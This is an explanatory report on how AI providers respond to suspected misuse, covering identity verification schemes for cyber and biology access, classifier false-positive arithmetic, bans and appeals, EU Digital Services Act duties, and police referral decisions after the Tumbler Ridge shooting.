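Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that the pathogens in the report occur naturally in various parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military employer doesn't prove an offensive purpose either, since the US military also researches infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz said it was impossible to tell from the cases how, if at all, the research was related to a weapons programme.

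The scientists' efforts to hide their location are ambiguous too. Koblentz said that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that scientists may just want the best tools for their work. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks so they could have the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

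An invented example shows how much these clues are worth. Suppose that in a country with a weapons programme, 1 in 1,000 of the biologists who use Claude works for that programme, knowingly or not. Half of those people work at military institutes, compared with 5% of the country's other biologists. For a biologist at a military institute, the odds of weapons work are

(1 / 999) × (50 / 5) = 0.010, or a probability of about 1%

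The employer makes weapons work ten times as likely, but about 99 of every 100 biologists at these institutes would still have nothing to do with it. If Anthropic does not serve the country, a hidden location adds almost no evidence of weapons work, because nearly everyone there has to hide their location to use Claude. It would be stronger evidence in a supported country, where an honest biologist has less reason to hide their location.

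A 1% chance that someone is developing weapons could justify refusing to help them with the most dangerous experiments, because missing a real case might kill many people, but it could not justify calling them a weapons developer. Weber argued that researchers in Russia, China and North Korea should have no access to such capable models, because those countries continue to develop prohibited weapons. That position is defensible for a narrow set of capabilities, even if nearly everyone it excludes is innocent. It is much harder to defend if it also denies them ordinary help with vaccines, diagnosis or statistics.

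Weapons work is also rare among people with the right skills. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. This is reassuring about individuals but less so about state programmes, which may employ many scientists for years without carrying out an attack.

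Koblentz would judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, the source of the money and other evidence that the country has an active programme. A provider can often find the publications and affiliations in public records. Evidence of a secret programme is more likely to come from a government, and a provider that guesses may treat every laboratory in a rival country as suspect.

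The US government has no general system for checking the biological risks of AI models, and no federal policy requires developers to assess them. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases but noted that it did so voluntarily. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for government review, possibly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Government testing could show which capabilities need protection, but a provider would still have to decide about individual scientists.

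A reviewer can check how much of the suspicion comes from the country or employer. For example, the reviewer can replace the institution's name with that of a similar one in a supported country, such as a US Army laboratory, and show the file to a colleague who hasn't seen the original. If the colleague would still block the request, the research itself is the reason for concern. If the colleague would approve it, the reviewer should record the institution or country as the reason and look for evidence about the scientist before calling the case misuse.

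## Checking who the user is

A provider can ask users for proof of identity beforehand instead of guessing who sent a request. Trusted access is a programme that gives verified users fewer restrictions in a sensitive field, while the public gets a more cautious model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most security work, and professionals who need more access have to apply.

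### What each step proves

Suppose a testing firm with three employees wants Claude to write exploits against a client's online shop. Under the current rules, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the owner first shows a passport or other photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. This proves that a real person matches the document, but not that the person is honest or that the same person will be using the account next month. The check is useful mainly because it makes a later ban harder to evade, since a fraudster can open many email accounts but probably has only one genuine passport.

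The firm then has to prove that it exists and does this kind of work. It can show a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. If it has neither, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register, and says that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. This evidence shows that the firm has probably done honest work before, but not that the shop has agreed to this test. A criminal could also get around the registration requirement by buying an old company.

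Next, the firm describes what it will use the model for. Anyone can write a plausible description, so this proves little by itself, but the provider can compare it with the firm's later behaviour. OpenAI also makes the answers on its application form for organisations part of the customer's contract, so it may be able to act on a false answer without proving what the customer meant to do.

The provider then decides which restrictions to lift. Anthropic's scheme changes only its hacking safeguards, so an approved tester who asks about biological viruses gets the same treatment as anyone else. Even for hacking, every tier bans extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. An approval email published by Fintable (2026) included a form for reporting mistaken blocks. Approved users can still expect some mistaken blocks because many of the same classifiers still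 run.

Monitoring continues after approval. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), security specialists accept closer surveillance in exchange for access without the usual filters. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data, although organisations with an exemption for its strongest models can use zero data retention for internal work. Monitoring can reveal what an identity check misses. Litan, an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025), made this point about an earlier OpenAI check, which verified organisations but not their individual users.

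Finally, the provider can withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to do this at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Withdrawing access stops further use, but the user keeps any exploit the model has already written. Providers also withdraw access by mistake or to correct their own mistakes. OpenAI removed some individuals from its scheme after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not promise to readmit them.

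Approval of a firm doesn't cover the firm's customers, whom the provider hasn't checked. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for client work. In the simplest arrangement, only the firm's staff use Claude, and the client receives a finished report. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers instruct the model directly. Such products would let an approved firm resell restricted access.

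### The hacking schemes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who gave more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and know-your-customer checks, the kind banks use.

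 Since 1 October, they have also needed a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that they use to sign in.

Anthropic started two programmes in April. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported roughly 50 initial partners and announced about 150 more. By then, the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The Cyber Verification Program was open to applications, but at first it had one access tier and covered only the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them.

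| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on GPT-6 Astra | No fixed time |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, and specialised hacking models | No fixed time |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Target of two days |
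| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-ins and writing exploits | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing systems such as power grids | No target; reviewed with the US government |

Both companies reserve their most dangerous capabilities for organisations. OpenAI requires an additional approval for its GPT-6 Cyber model and accepts requests for it only from network addresses that the customer has registered.

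AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours after the application. The newsletter's guess is that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published write-ups or conference talks. A quick decision could mean that the evidence was easy to check or that nobody checked it carefully. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many applicants a provider rejects and how many approved users it later removes for abuse, which they can't learn from the number of partners.

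### The biology schemes

OpenAI's biology scheme gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. At launch in April, OpenAI limited access to organisations that did legitimate research, worked to improve human health and had strong security controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that by June, eligible organisations anywhere in the world could apply.

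The scheme now has two tiers, Discovery and Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Discovery as suited to everyday work, such as reading papers and planning experiments, and Research as meant for frontier biology. Discovery users get an older model and stricter monitoring. Research users can do more harm, but they have also passed a further review.

An applicant has to verify the organisation and explain the intended research. A verified owner or administrator must accept the terms before anyone can use the model. At a US university without a suitable contract, the head of a laboratory can apply, but approval doesn't extend to other laboratories. Both tiers cover internal work only.

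Anthropic enrolled the first biologists in its own programme in August. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company now offers that model to vetted organisations in the life sciences as well as security.

Verification solves less of the problem in biology. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases apparently had real skills and, in some cases, real institutions, so several might have passed an identity check if they had lived in a supported country. The provider would still have had to decide whether to trust the institution, but it would not have had to guess who the scientists were from a server address and a random email account.

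### What a flag means in a verified group

Suppose verification works well, and only 1 session in 20,000 from approved users is abusive, compared with 1 in 1,000 among the public. Both rates are invented. A classifier that catches 93.1% of abusive sessions and flags 5% of legitimate ones would give these results for a million sessions:

| | Abusive | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47 | 49,998 | 50,045 |
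| Not flagged | 3 | 949,952 | 949,955 |
| Total | 50 | 999,950 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 flag in 1,000 is correct, compared with 1 in 55 among the public. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need almost 90 hours to find one abusive session.

The real figure could be even lower, because approved testers do the kind of work that triggers hacking classifiers. At the rates measured for the Iris Cyber Probe on Gray Swan's small sample of security-testing sessions, about 1 flag in 4,300 would be correct.

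Automatically banning users after a single flag would therefore punish about a thousand honest professionals for each abuser. A second check that kept 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones would raise the share of flags that are correct to 7.7%, which would still leave about 12 innocent users flagged for each abusive one.

Abuse by an approved user may do more harm, though, because approved users have more powerful tools. In the earlier illustrative figures, a wrongful ban does 500 units of harm and a missed fraud does 200. If missing abuse by an approved user does 2,000, the provider should ban when the probability of abuse is above 20%, so 7.7% is still too low. But a short suspension that does only 50 units of harm to an innocent user is worthwhile above 2.4%. After two flags, the provider could reasonably pause the account while someone phones the firm.

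A single flag should start an inquiry, and the firm's application can make that inquiry much quicker. Suppose the application lists the systems the firm has permission to test. If 90% of the abusive flagged sessions involve a system that isn't on the list, but only 0.1% of the legitimate ones do, checking the list leaves 42 correct flags and 50 false ones. Precision rises to 46%, and a call to the firm's security contact could resolve many of the remaining cases. This works only if the list is current, and a tester who takes on a new client on Friday may not update it until Monday.

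### Who is left out

A freelance tester who applies as an individual can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, even with a signed contract from every client. A one-person company could apply, but it would need an accreditation or similar proof because it can't meet the requirement for two certified testers. OpenAI excludes anyone under 18 and people in some regions, and its support staff can't override a verification decision. A biologist working alone can't get access to GPT-Rosalind, and its plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities.

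One reason to favour organisations is that they usually have staff who might notice a colleague's abuse, an administrator who can remove a user, and someone the provider can contact when a flag appears. For a freelancer, the provider could contact the client instead. The freelancer would name the client, and the provider would confirm each test with that client directly. This would prove permission for the specific test, which a firm's accreditation does not. It would take more staff time, so the provider might have to limit how many freelancers it admits.

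A hobbyist who wants to remove advertising from their own television may be able to get Defense Access as an individual researcher, but handing over a passport and describing a programme of security work is a lot to ask for such a small project. Helton triggered Claude's safeguards by asking about the settings of git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. In cases like these, the provider should fix the classifier rather than rely on verification, which makes honest people give up privacy to make up for the classifier's false positives.

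### Leaked documents and stolen accounts

Identity checks also create a risk that the data they collect will be stolen. An outside company, Persona, handles Anthropic's ID and selfie checks, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Anthropic has said it won't train its models on the data, but that doesn't prevent theft, and people can't change their face as they would a leaked password. Criminals could also use a list of everyone with access to a powerful hacking model to choose which accounts to steal.

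The provider can reduce this risk by keeping only the result of the check and deleting the documents as soon as the law allows. However, it needs to keep some identifying information to recognise a banned person who applies again. It could also ask for less proof when someone wants less dangerous capabilities, and require the most sensitive documents only for the most dangerous ones.

Anyone who steals an approved account gets its privileges without passing any check. OpenAI's physical keys make this harder because the secret used for signing in can't leave the device. But an owner who loses every key has to use a recovery code and wait 48 hours, and one who has also lost the codes may lose the account permanently.

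Software often signs in with an API key, a long password sent with each request. Defense Access currently requires organisations to replace these keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average, which is long enough for an attack. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access won't allow these keys, and Anthropic's two higher tiers already require organisations to turn them off. But Anthropic relies on organisations to attest to other protections, such as background checks on staff. Malicious software on an approved user's computer could also send requests after the user has signed in. The provider therefore still has to watch for sudden changes in how an account is used.

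### People who use another model instead

If a provider turns someone away, they can download an open-weight model, such as those that refused almost nothing in CyberDualEval, and use it without monitoring. If such a model can do the task well, an identity check mostly inconveniences honest users, and the provider may lose its only chance to notice dishonest ones.

Verification is more useful for capabilities that the downloadable models don't have. An attacker who can't get Mythos has to use a weaker model, and may fail or take longer. Providers should compare their restricted models with the best downloadable ones whenever either improves, and stop requiring verification for any capability that no longer gives an attacker much extra help. Such a comparison would probably support keeping checks on the most advanced exploit work while dropping them for much of what ordinary testers and device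 owners need.

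## Warnings, bans and appeals

A provider learns who owns an account from an identity check, but someone still has to decide what to do when a classifier flags that account. An honest user can lose years of work because of a ban, so the reviewer should be able to defend the decision later to a colleague who has never seen the case.

### Reviewing a flagged account

Suppose a classifier flags an account whose owner asked for a fake bank email and a matching login page. The reviewer starts with the conversation around the request, then reads a few of the account's other sessions, including some picked at random. Reading everything would take too long and intrude on the user's privacy for little benefit. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and has them work in secure systems under confidentiality rules.

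The reviewer then writes down the most plausible innocent explanation and what would rule it out. Here, the user might be testing staff at their own workplace. A later question about how to calm a customer who has lost money would rule that out. Doing this early helps because the reviewer saw the alarming request first and will tend to interpret everything else in light of it. If nothing in the logs could rule out the innocent explanation, reading more of them won't settle the case.

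The reviewer next checks linked accounts. If the user shares a payment card with a banned fraudster, the reviewer should find out how many other people use that card. Links can also support the user's case. An account on a hospital's group licence, alongside others that write safety courses, is more likely to be the trainer's.

The reviewer can then decide that the user broke the rules, that they didn't, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. In the last case, the provider can still block the login page and ask the user about it.

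The reviewer records the rule, the requests that broke it, the innocent explanation and the evidence against that explanation, and why a milder sanction wouldn't have been enough. A one-word note such as "phishing" is almost useless in an appeal.

### From a blocked answer to a ban

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations among the factors that determine its response. The main options are these:

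| Sanction | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked answer | Prevents the harm at once and costs an honest user little | The user can reword the request |
| Warning | An honest user can correct a mistake without losing anything | A fraudster learns that the provider has noticed |
| Loss of one feature | Removes the tool the user abused and leaves the rest | Useless if the abuse needs only ordinary chat |
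| Suspension | Stops the activity while the provider investigates | An honest user may miss a deadline |
| Ban on the person and all linked accounts | Stops a fraudster from switching to a spare account | One wrong link can punish someone uninvolved |

A warning works best when the user may not have known the rule. For some violations, OpenAI's warning gives users a deadline to fix the problem, and OpenAI may close the account if they don't. Users can appeal the warning. API customers connect their own software to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic bases its warnings to them on the amount of violating activity across the customer's whole account. This makes sense for a customer with thousands of users, because one bad user shouldn't put the whole company under suspicion. But a few very dangerous requests could be too little activity to prompt a warning, so the provider needs a separate trigger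 for those.

Removing a user's access to one feature is a suitable response to abuse that depends on that feature. For example, OpenAI can stop a user from sharing particular content, or remove a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user set up for a particular task) from its public store.

Suspension makes sense when someone may have stolen the account, since the owner is then a victim. Suspension can also affect people who did nothing unusual, because Anthropic sometimes puts a whole organisation on hold. Members whose own accounts are in good standing can then request a review.

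A provider shouldn't have to go through these steps in order. It should be able to ban someone who is already emptying victims' bank accounts without warning them first. But a provider that distrusts its own classifier should keep to the milder sanctions until it has fixed it. OpenAI apparently didn't do this when it banned people for reverse engineering their own devices.

### When Google disabled a whole account

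For a company with many services, it matters how much a ban covers. On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. He lost the account while trying to complete an identity check required to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding app, according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026). TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reports that Google claimed a bot had created the account or used it alongside several others. Google may delete an account once it has been disabled for a year.

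Millions of people saw the post, and many developers concluded that using Gemini could cost them their email. They had some reason to worry. In February, Google had cut off Antigravity users over their use of outside tools. Varun Mohan, a Google executive, said that they had lost only Antigravity, but PiunikaWeb (2026) found users who said that Google had disabled their entire accounts. One of them posted Google's email, which mentioned a policy violation but no exact reason. Google staff later announced an automatic unban for everyone affected, in the forum thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*

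Google restored Dunnagan's account within a day. On 30 November it called the suspension "a mistake on our part", saying that its automated checks for hijacking and other abuse had raised a false alarm and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI use. It said people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity normally get a warning first and then lose access only to that service. It also promised to let more people recover their accounts by text message. TechSpot notes that some users doubted Google's explanation, and that others said their files and emails had disappeared by the time they got their accounts back.

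A wrongful ban from Claude or ChatGPT takes away a useful tool, but one from Google can also take away someone's email, photos and ability to reset passwords on other sites. If losing a whole Google account is ten times as harmful as the wrongful ban in the earlier illustrative figures, the threshold for a ban rises from 71% to 96%. Closing the email account as well would prevent little extra harm if the fraudster had used only Gemini.

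Disabling everything is reasonable when the evidence concerns the account as a whole. A thief with the password can read the owner's mail, so Google should lock the whole account until the owner proves their identity. But the owner then needs a quick way back in. Dunnagan had a viral post and a personal promise of help from a Google DeepMind employee, while most people, as Sharma points out, have only the appeal form.

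Restrictions can also spread from one service to another. Ed Andersen, another developer, said that an attempt to buy fried chicken with an Android phone led Google to freeze his payments account. The freeze stopped his advertising income, which led to his YouTube channel being suspended from the programme that pays creators. Before a provider disables one service, it should check which others depend on it.

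### What a notice should contain

A fair notice gives the user enough information to contest the decision. For the fake login page, it might read:

"On 3 March you asked for a page that imitates a bank's website and saves the passwords people enter. This breaks our rule against phishing. An automated system flagged the request, and a trained reviewer made the decision. We have closed your account permanently. You can download your data, and you can appeal once, until 3 September."

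A hospital trainer could answer this notice by sending a letter from the hospital or pointing out that the page saved nothing. If the notice mentioned only "a policy violation", the trainer would have to guess which of several hundred requests had led to it. The word "once" also matters, because a user who expects a second chance may write only a few lines.

The provider's notice to the user can leave out the classifier's score and the traits used to link accounts, since a fraudster would use them to avoid detection. The provider may also have to delay the notice if it has reported the user to the police.

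OpenAI's practice seems to fall between these two kinds of notice. OpenAI tells users on its help page to look for the reason in the notification they received, but says on its content moderation page only that it "may notify" them with details and reasons.

### How an appeal should run

Anthropic's users have to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. There, they can also delete or export their data, although Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation. OpenAI includes an appeal link in its email notice and has a separate form for people who can't open the email. OpenAI asks users to explain why the decision was wrong. If someone else may have used the account, it also asks for the relevant dates and what the user has done to secure the account.

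A different reviewer should decide the appeal. Ideally, this person would form a provisional view from the evidence and the user's explanation before learning why the first reviewer imposed the ban, because it's easier to agree with a colleague than to overrule one. The second reviewer should be able to reduce a sanction as well as confirm or cancel it, and should check the user's claims independently where possible. For example, if the appeal mentions a hospital, the reviewer could phone it on the number from its website instead of the one in the appeal.

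A provider that normally deletes its logs after 30 days should keep the flagged exchanges, the surrounding conversation and the first reviewer's notes as evidence until the appeal period ends. If a customer has zero data retention, the only copy of the exchanges may be on the customer's systems, so the provider should ask the customer to preserve it.

OpenAI says it reverses the sanction if an appeal succeeds. The provider should also restore any linked accounts it closed for the same reason, clear the user's record, and correct the case's label before anyone trains a classifier on it. Speed matters too, because an honest user stays locked out while waiting for a reply. Anthropic says on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch.

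### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA) gives some users a legal right to reasons and an appeal. Under Article 17, hosting services, which store information at a user's request, must give reasons when they restrict a user because of content the user provided. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also make users' information available to the public. Platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not use only automated systems to decide them. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision isn't binding. Micro and small companies are generally exempt from the platform duties.

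These categories don't fit chatbots well. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts. Other scholars object that the model, rather than the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that private conversations don't make ChatGPT an online platform, because the public can't see them. But they argue that custom GPTs do, because any registered user can find the public ones.

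If they are right, a user whose public GPT OpenAI removes can demand reasons, complain and take the dispute to an outside body. A user whom OpenAI bans over a private conversation has a clear right only to the reasons, and even that depends on the disputed point about prompts. If the ban also removed the user's published GPTs, the user could argue that the complaint rules apply to the whole ban.

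On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of about 185.6 million such users for ChatGPT search in the six months to September. By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with additional duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, also list independent audits and data access for researchers among these duties.

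The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it an open question whether the chat function will ever get its own designation. Designation as a search engine doesn't by itself give users a right to appeal a ban, because Articles 20 and 21 apply to platforms. The risk assessment could still cover wrongful bans, since they can affect freedom of expression.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their duties under the EU Digital Services Act cautiously. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes ChatGPT among the services it covers and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 of the act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the act, but its overview doesn't list them.

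Most experience with settling disputes through outside bodies comes from social media. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. Just over 3,300 were within its scope, and most of those concerned Facebook. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues say that problems with platforms' participation and with information sharing limit how well the system works. Information sharing would probably be a bigger problem for chatbots, because the outside body would need to read a private conversation instead of a public post.

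### What providers publish

Anthropic has published totals for each half-year since July 2024, beginning with Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages below follow from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
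| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year and reversed about 25 times as many bans. Its bans may have become less accurate as their number grew, Anthropic may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or a single faulty rule may have caused thousands of bans that the company later reversed together. Separate totals for fraud, unsupported regions and other reasons would help outsiders tell these explanations apart.

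The periods may not be fully comparable either. In August 2025, Anthropic described its sanctions as responses to breaches of its use policy. By January 2026, it had added its terms of service and regional rules to the description, but didn't say whether it had changed how it counted bans. Some appeals and reversals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The company's DSA reports don't supply those totals either, because they cover only the EU, count warnings as suspensions, and may count several actions against the same piece of content.

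Agence Europe cites Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years and 30% of these were reversed. This is almost three times Anthropic's latest reversal rate. But those decisions came from online platforms and included the removal of single posts, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes.

### Estimating how many bans are wrong

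Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, receives 500 appeals and reverses 100 of the bans. Reversals are then 20% of appeals and 1% of bans, but neither figure is the rate of wrongful bans.

Using 20% as the share of bans that were wrong assumes that the people who appealed were typical of everyone the provider banned. They probably weren't, since fraudsters have less reason to appeal. The 1% figure is right only if every ban that nobody appealed was correct. Even if the provider decided all 500 appeals correctly, the other 9,500 bans could all be right or all be wrong, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 96%.

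A random audit narrows this range. The provider draws 400 of the 10,000 bans at random, whether or not the users appealed, and gives them to reviewers who didn't handle the cases and don't know how any appeal ended. Suppose they find that 24 of the bans were wrong:

estimated rate = 24 / 400 = 6%

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400) = 2.3 percentage points

The best estimate is that 600 of the bans were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 370 to 830 (3.7% to 8.3% of bans). If the 100 reversals were all correct, about 500 people wrongly lost their accounts and never got them back.

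The auditors won't be able to decide some cases. If they couldn't decide another 20 of the 400, the share of wrongful bans in the sample would be somewhere between 6% and 11%, and the provider should publish both figures. The auditors will also make mistakes. If they wrongly rejected 2% of the correct bans, those mistakes would account for seven or eight of the 24 bans they found wrongful, so a second auditor should check each of the 24.

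The logs may also mislead both the first reviewer and the auditor in the same way. A hospital trainer who asked only for the email would look just as suspicious the second time. The provider can reduce this problem by inviting everyone in the sample to explain their activity, including those who never appealed. It should also ask the auditors to judge separately whether each user broke the recorded rule and whether there was misuse, since a regional ban can be correct even if there was no misuse.

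At half an hour per case, the audit would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. A bigger provider would need hardly any more cases, because the margin of error depends almost entirely on sample size. Anthropic could estimate the error rate for its 11.4 million bans almost as precisely with a sample of 400, but it would need a separate sample for each type of ban to learn where the mistakes were.

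## Deciding whether to tell the police

A ban can take away a fraudster's main tool, but someone who intends to kill doesn't need a chatbot to do it. A provider that finds a user who may be planning violence therefore has to decide whether to tell the police. It has to predict what the user will do, usually from their words alone.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada who had described scenarios of gun violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the use policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that, based on what it could see at the time, OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

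The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI staff had considered alerting the authorities. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that some of them believed the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to contact Canadian police. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) describes court filings that also refer to internal warnings.

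On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The victims were the user's mother and 11-year-old half-brother, five students and a teacher's aide, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station. About 25 other people were injured, according to police figures in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

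OpenAI had already arranged to meet provincial officials the day after the shooting. The province said OpenAI didn't mention the account at that meeting, according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A day later, OpenAI asked the province how to reach the RCMP, Canada's federal police. So even if the reviewers had decided in June to refer the account to the police, they may not have had a ready way to do it.

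After the user's name became public, OpenAI found that the same person had a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It reported that account to the police too. The ban had not stopped the person from using ChatGPT, and OpenAI had not known that the conversations on the second account were theirs.

An amended lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine as well as inventing mass shooting scenarios, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). This could change how we judge the June decision. If the reviewers saw the request about the magazine, they had evidence of preparation that a novelist would be unlikely to produce. If the request came only from the second account, they couldn't have known about it, and the worse failure was not noticing that a banned user had returned.

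OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the attack. A referral would have given the police eight months to act, but nobody can know what they would have found or done.

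### How the test changed

O'Leary's letter of 26 February describes a change in the evidence OpenAI needs. Its reviewers had looked for credible and imminent planning. The company then made its criteria "more flexible" and no longer requires a conversation to show the target, means and timing, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing them with ChatGPT. The risk must still be imminent and credible.

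Three invented conversations show the difference. OpenAI hasn't published its detailed criteria, so the last two columns are estimates.

| What the user writes | Earlier test | Current test |
|---|---|---|
| The user names a former boss, has bought a gun and will be at the office on Friday | Refer | Refer |
| The user has raged about a school for weeks, admires past attackers and says that everyone will soon hear about it | Probably don't refer | Possibly refer |
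| The user describes a shooting in detail and asks whether the chapter is too long | Don't refer | Don't refer |

The third user may mention a target, a weapon and a date, so a reviewer can't decide just by counting the elements under either test. The second user's conversation is the hard case. The current test lets a reviewer act on it, but also covers more people who are angry, lonely or showing off.

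O'Leary says the change came "several months" before her letter, when OpenAI consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. She says OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today", but OpenAI had already discovered it. A provider that loosens its test should review recent cases that did not meet the old one, starting with those its staff disagreed about. O'Leary mentions no such review in her letter.

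To judge a new test, outsiders would also need to know how many accounts from June 2025 it would catch besides the one whose owner has since killed eight people, because it is easy to say that it would catch that one. Referring each of the others to the police would be reasonable if there were twenty, but the police could hardly have followed up 20,000.

By April, OpenAI had described a separate stage for these cases. Reviewers send cases with signs of serious real-world harm for deeper investigation, where investigators rate the risk against structured criteria and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. OpenAI also promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts with police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically check the thresholds in its automated systems. The threshold checks matter because reviewers can't refer a user whom no system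 has flagged.

### What 200 referrals can show

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. It will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*.

The count means little by itself. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which countries received them or how many led to arrests. Two invented providers could both report 200 referrals with very different results:

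| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts reviewed for possible violence | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Referrals in which police found a real danger | 100 | 4 |
| Dangerous users whom reviewers cleared | 5 | 150 |

Providers A and B each refer 200 users to the police. Half of A's referrals are correct, and its reviewers miss 5 of 105 dangerous users. At B, 2% are correct, and the reviewers miss 150 of 154. The number of referrals therefore doesn't show how well a provider identifies dangerous users. A rise from 200 to 400 would be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from more violent users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

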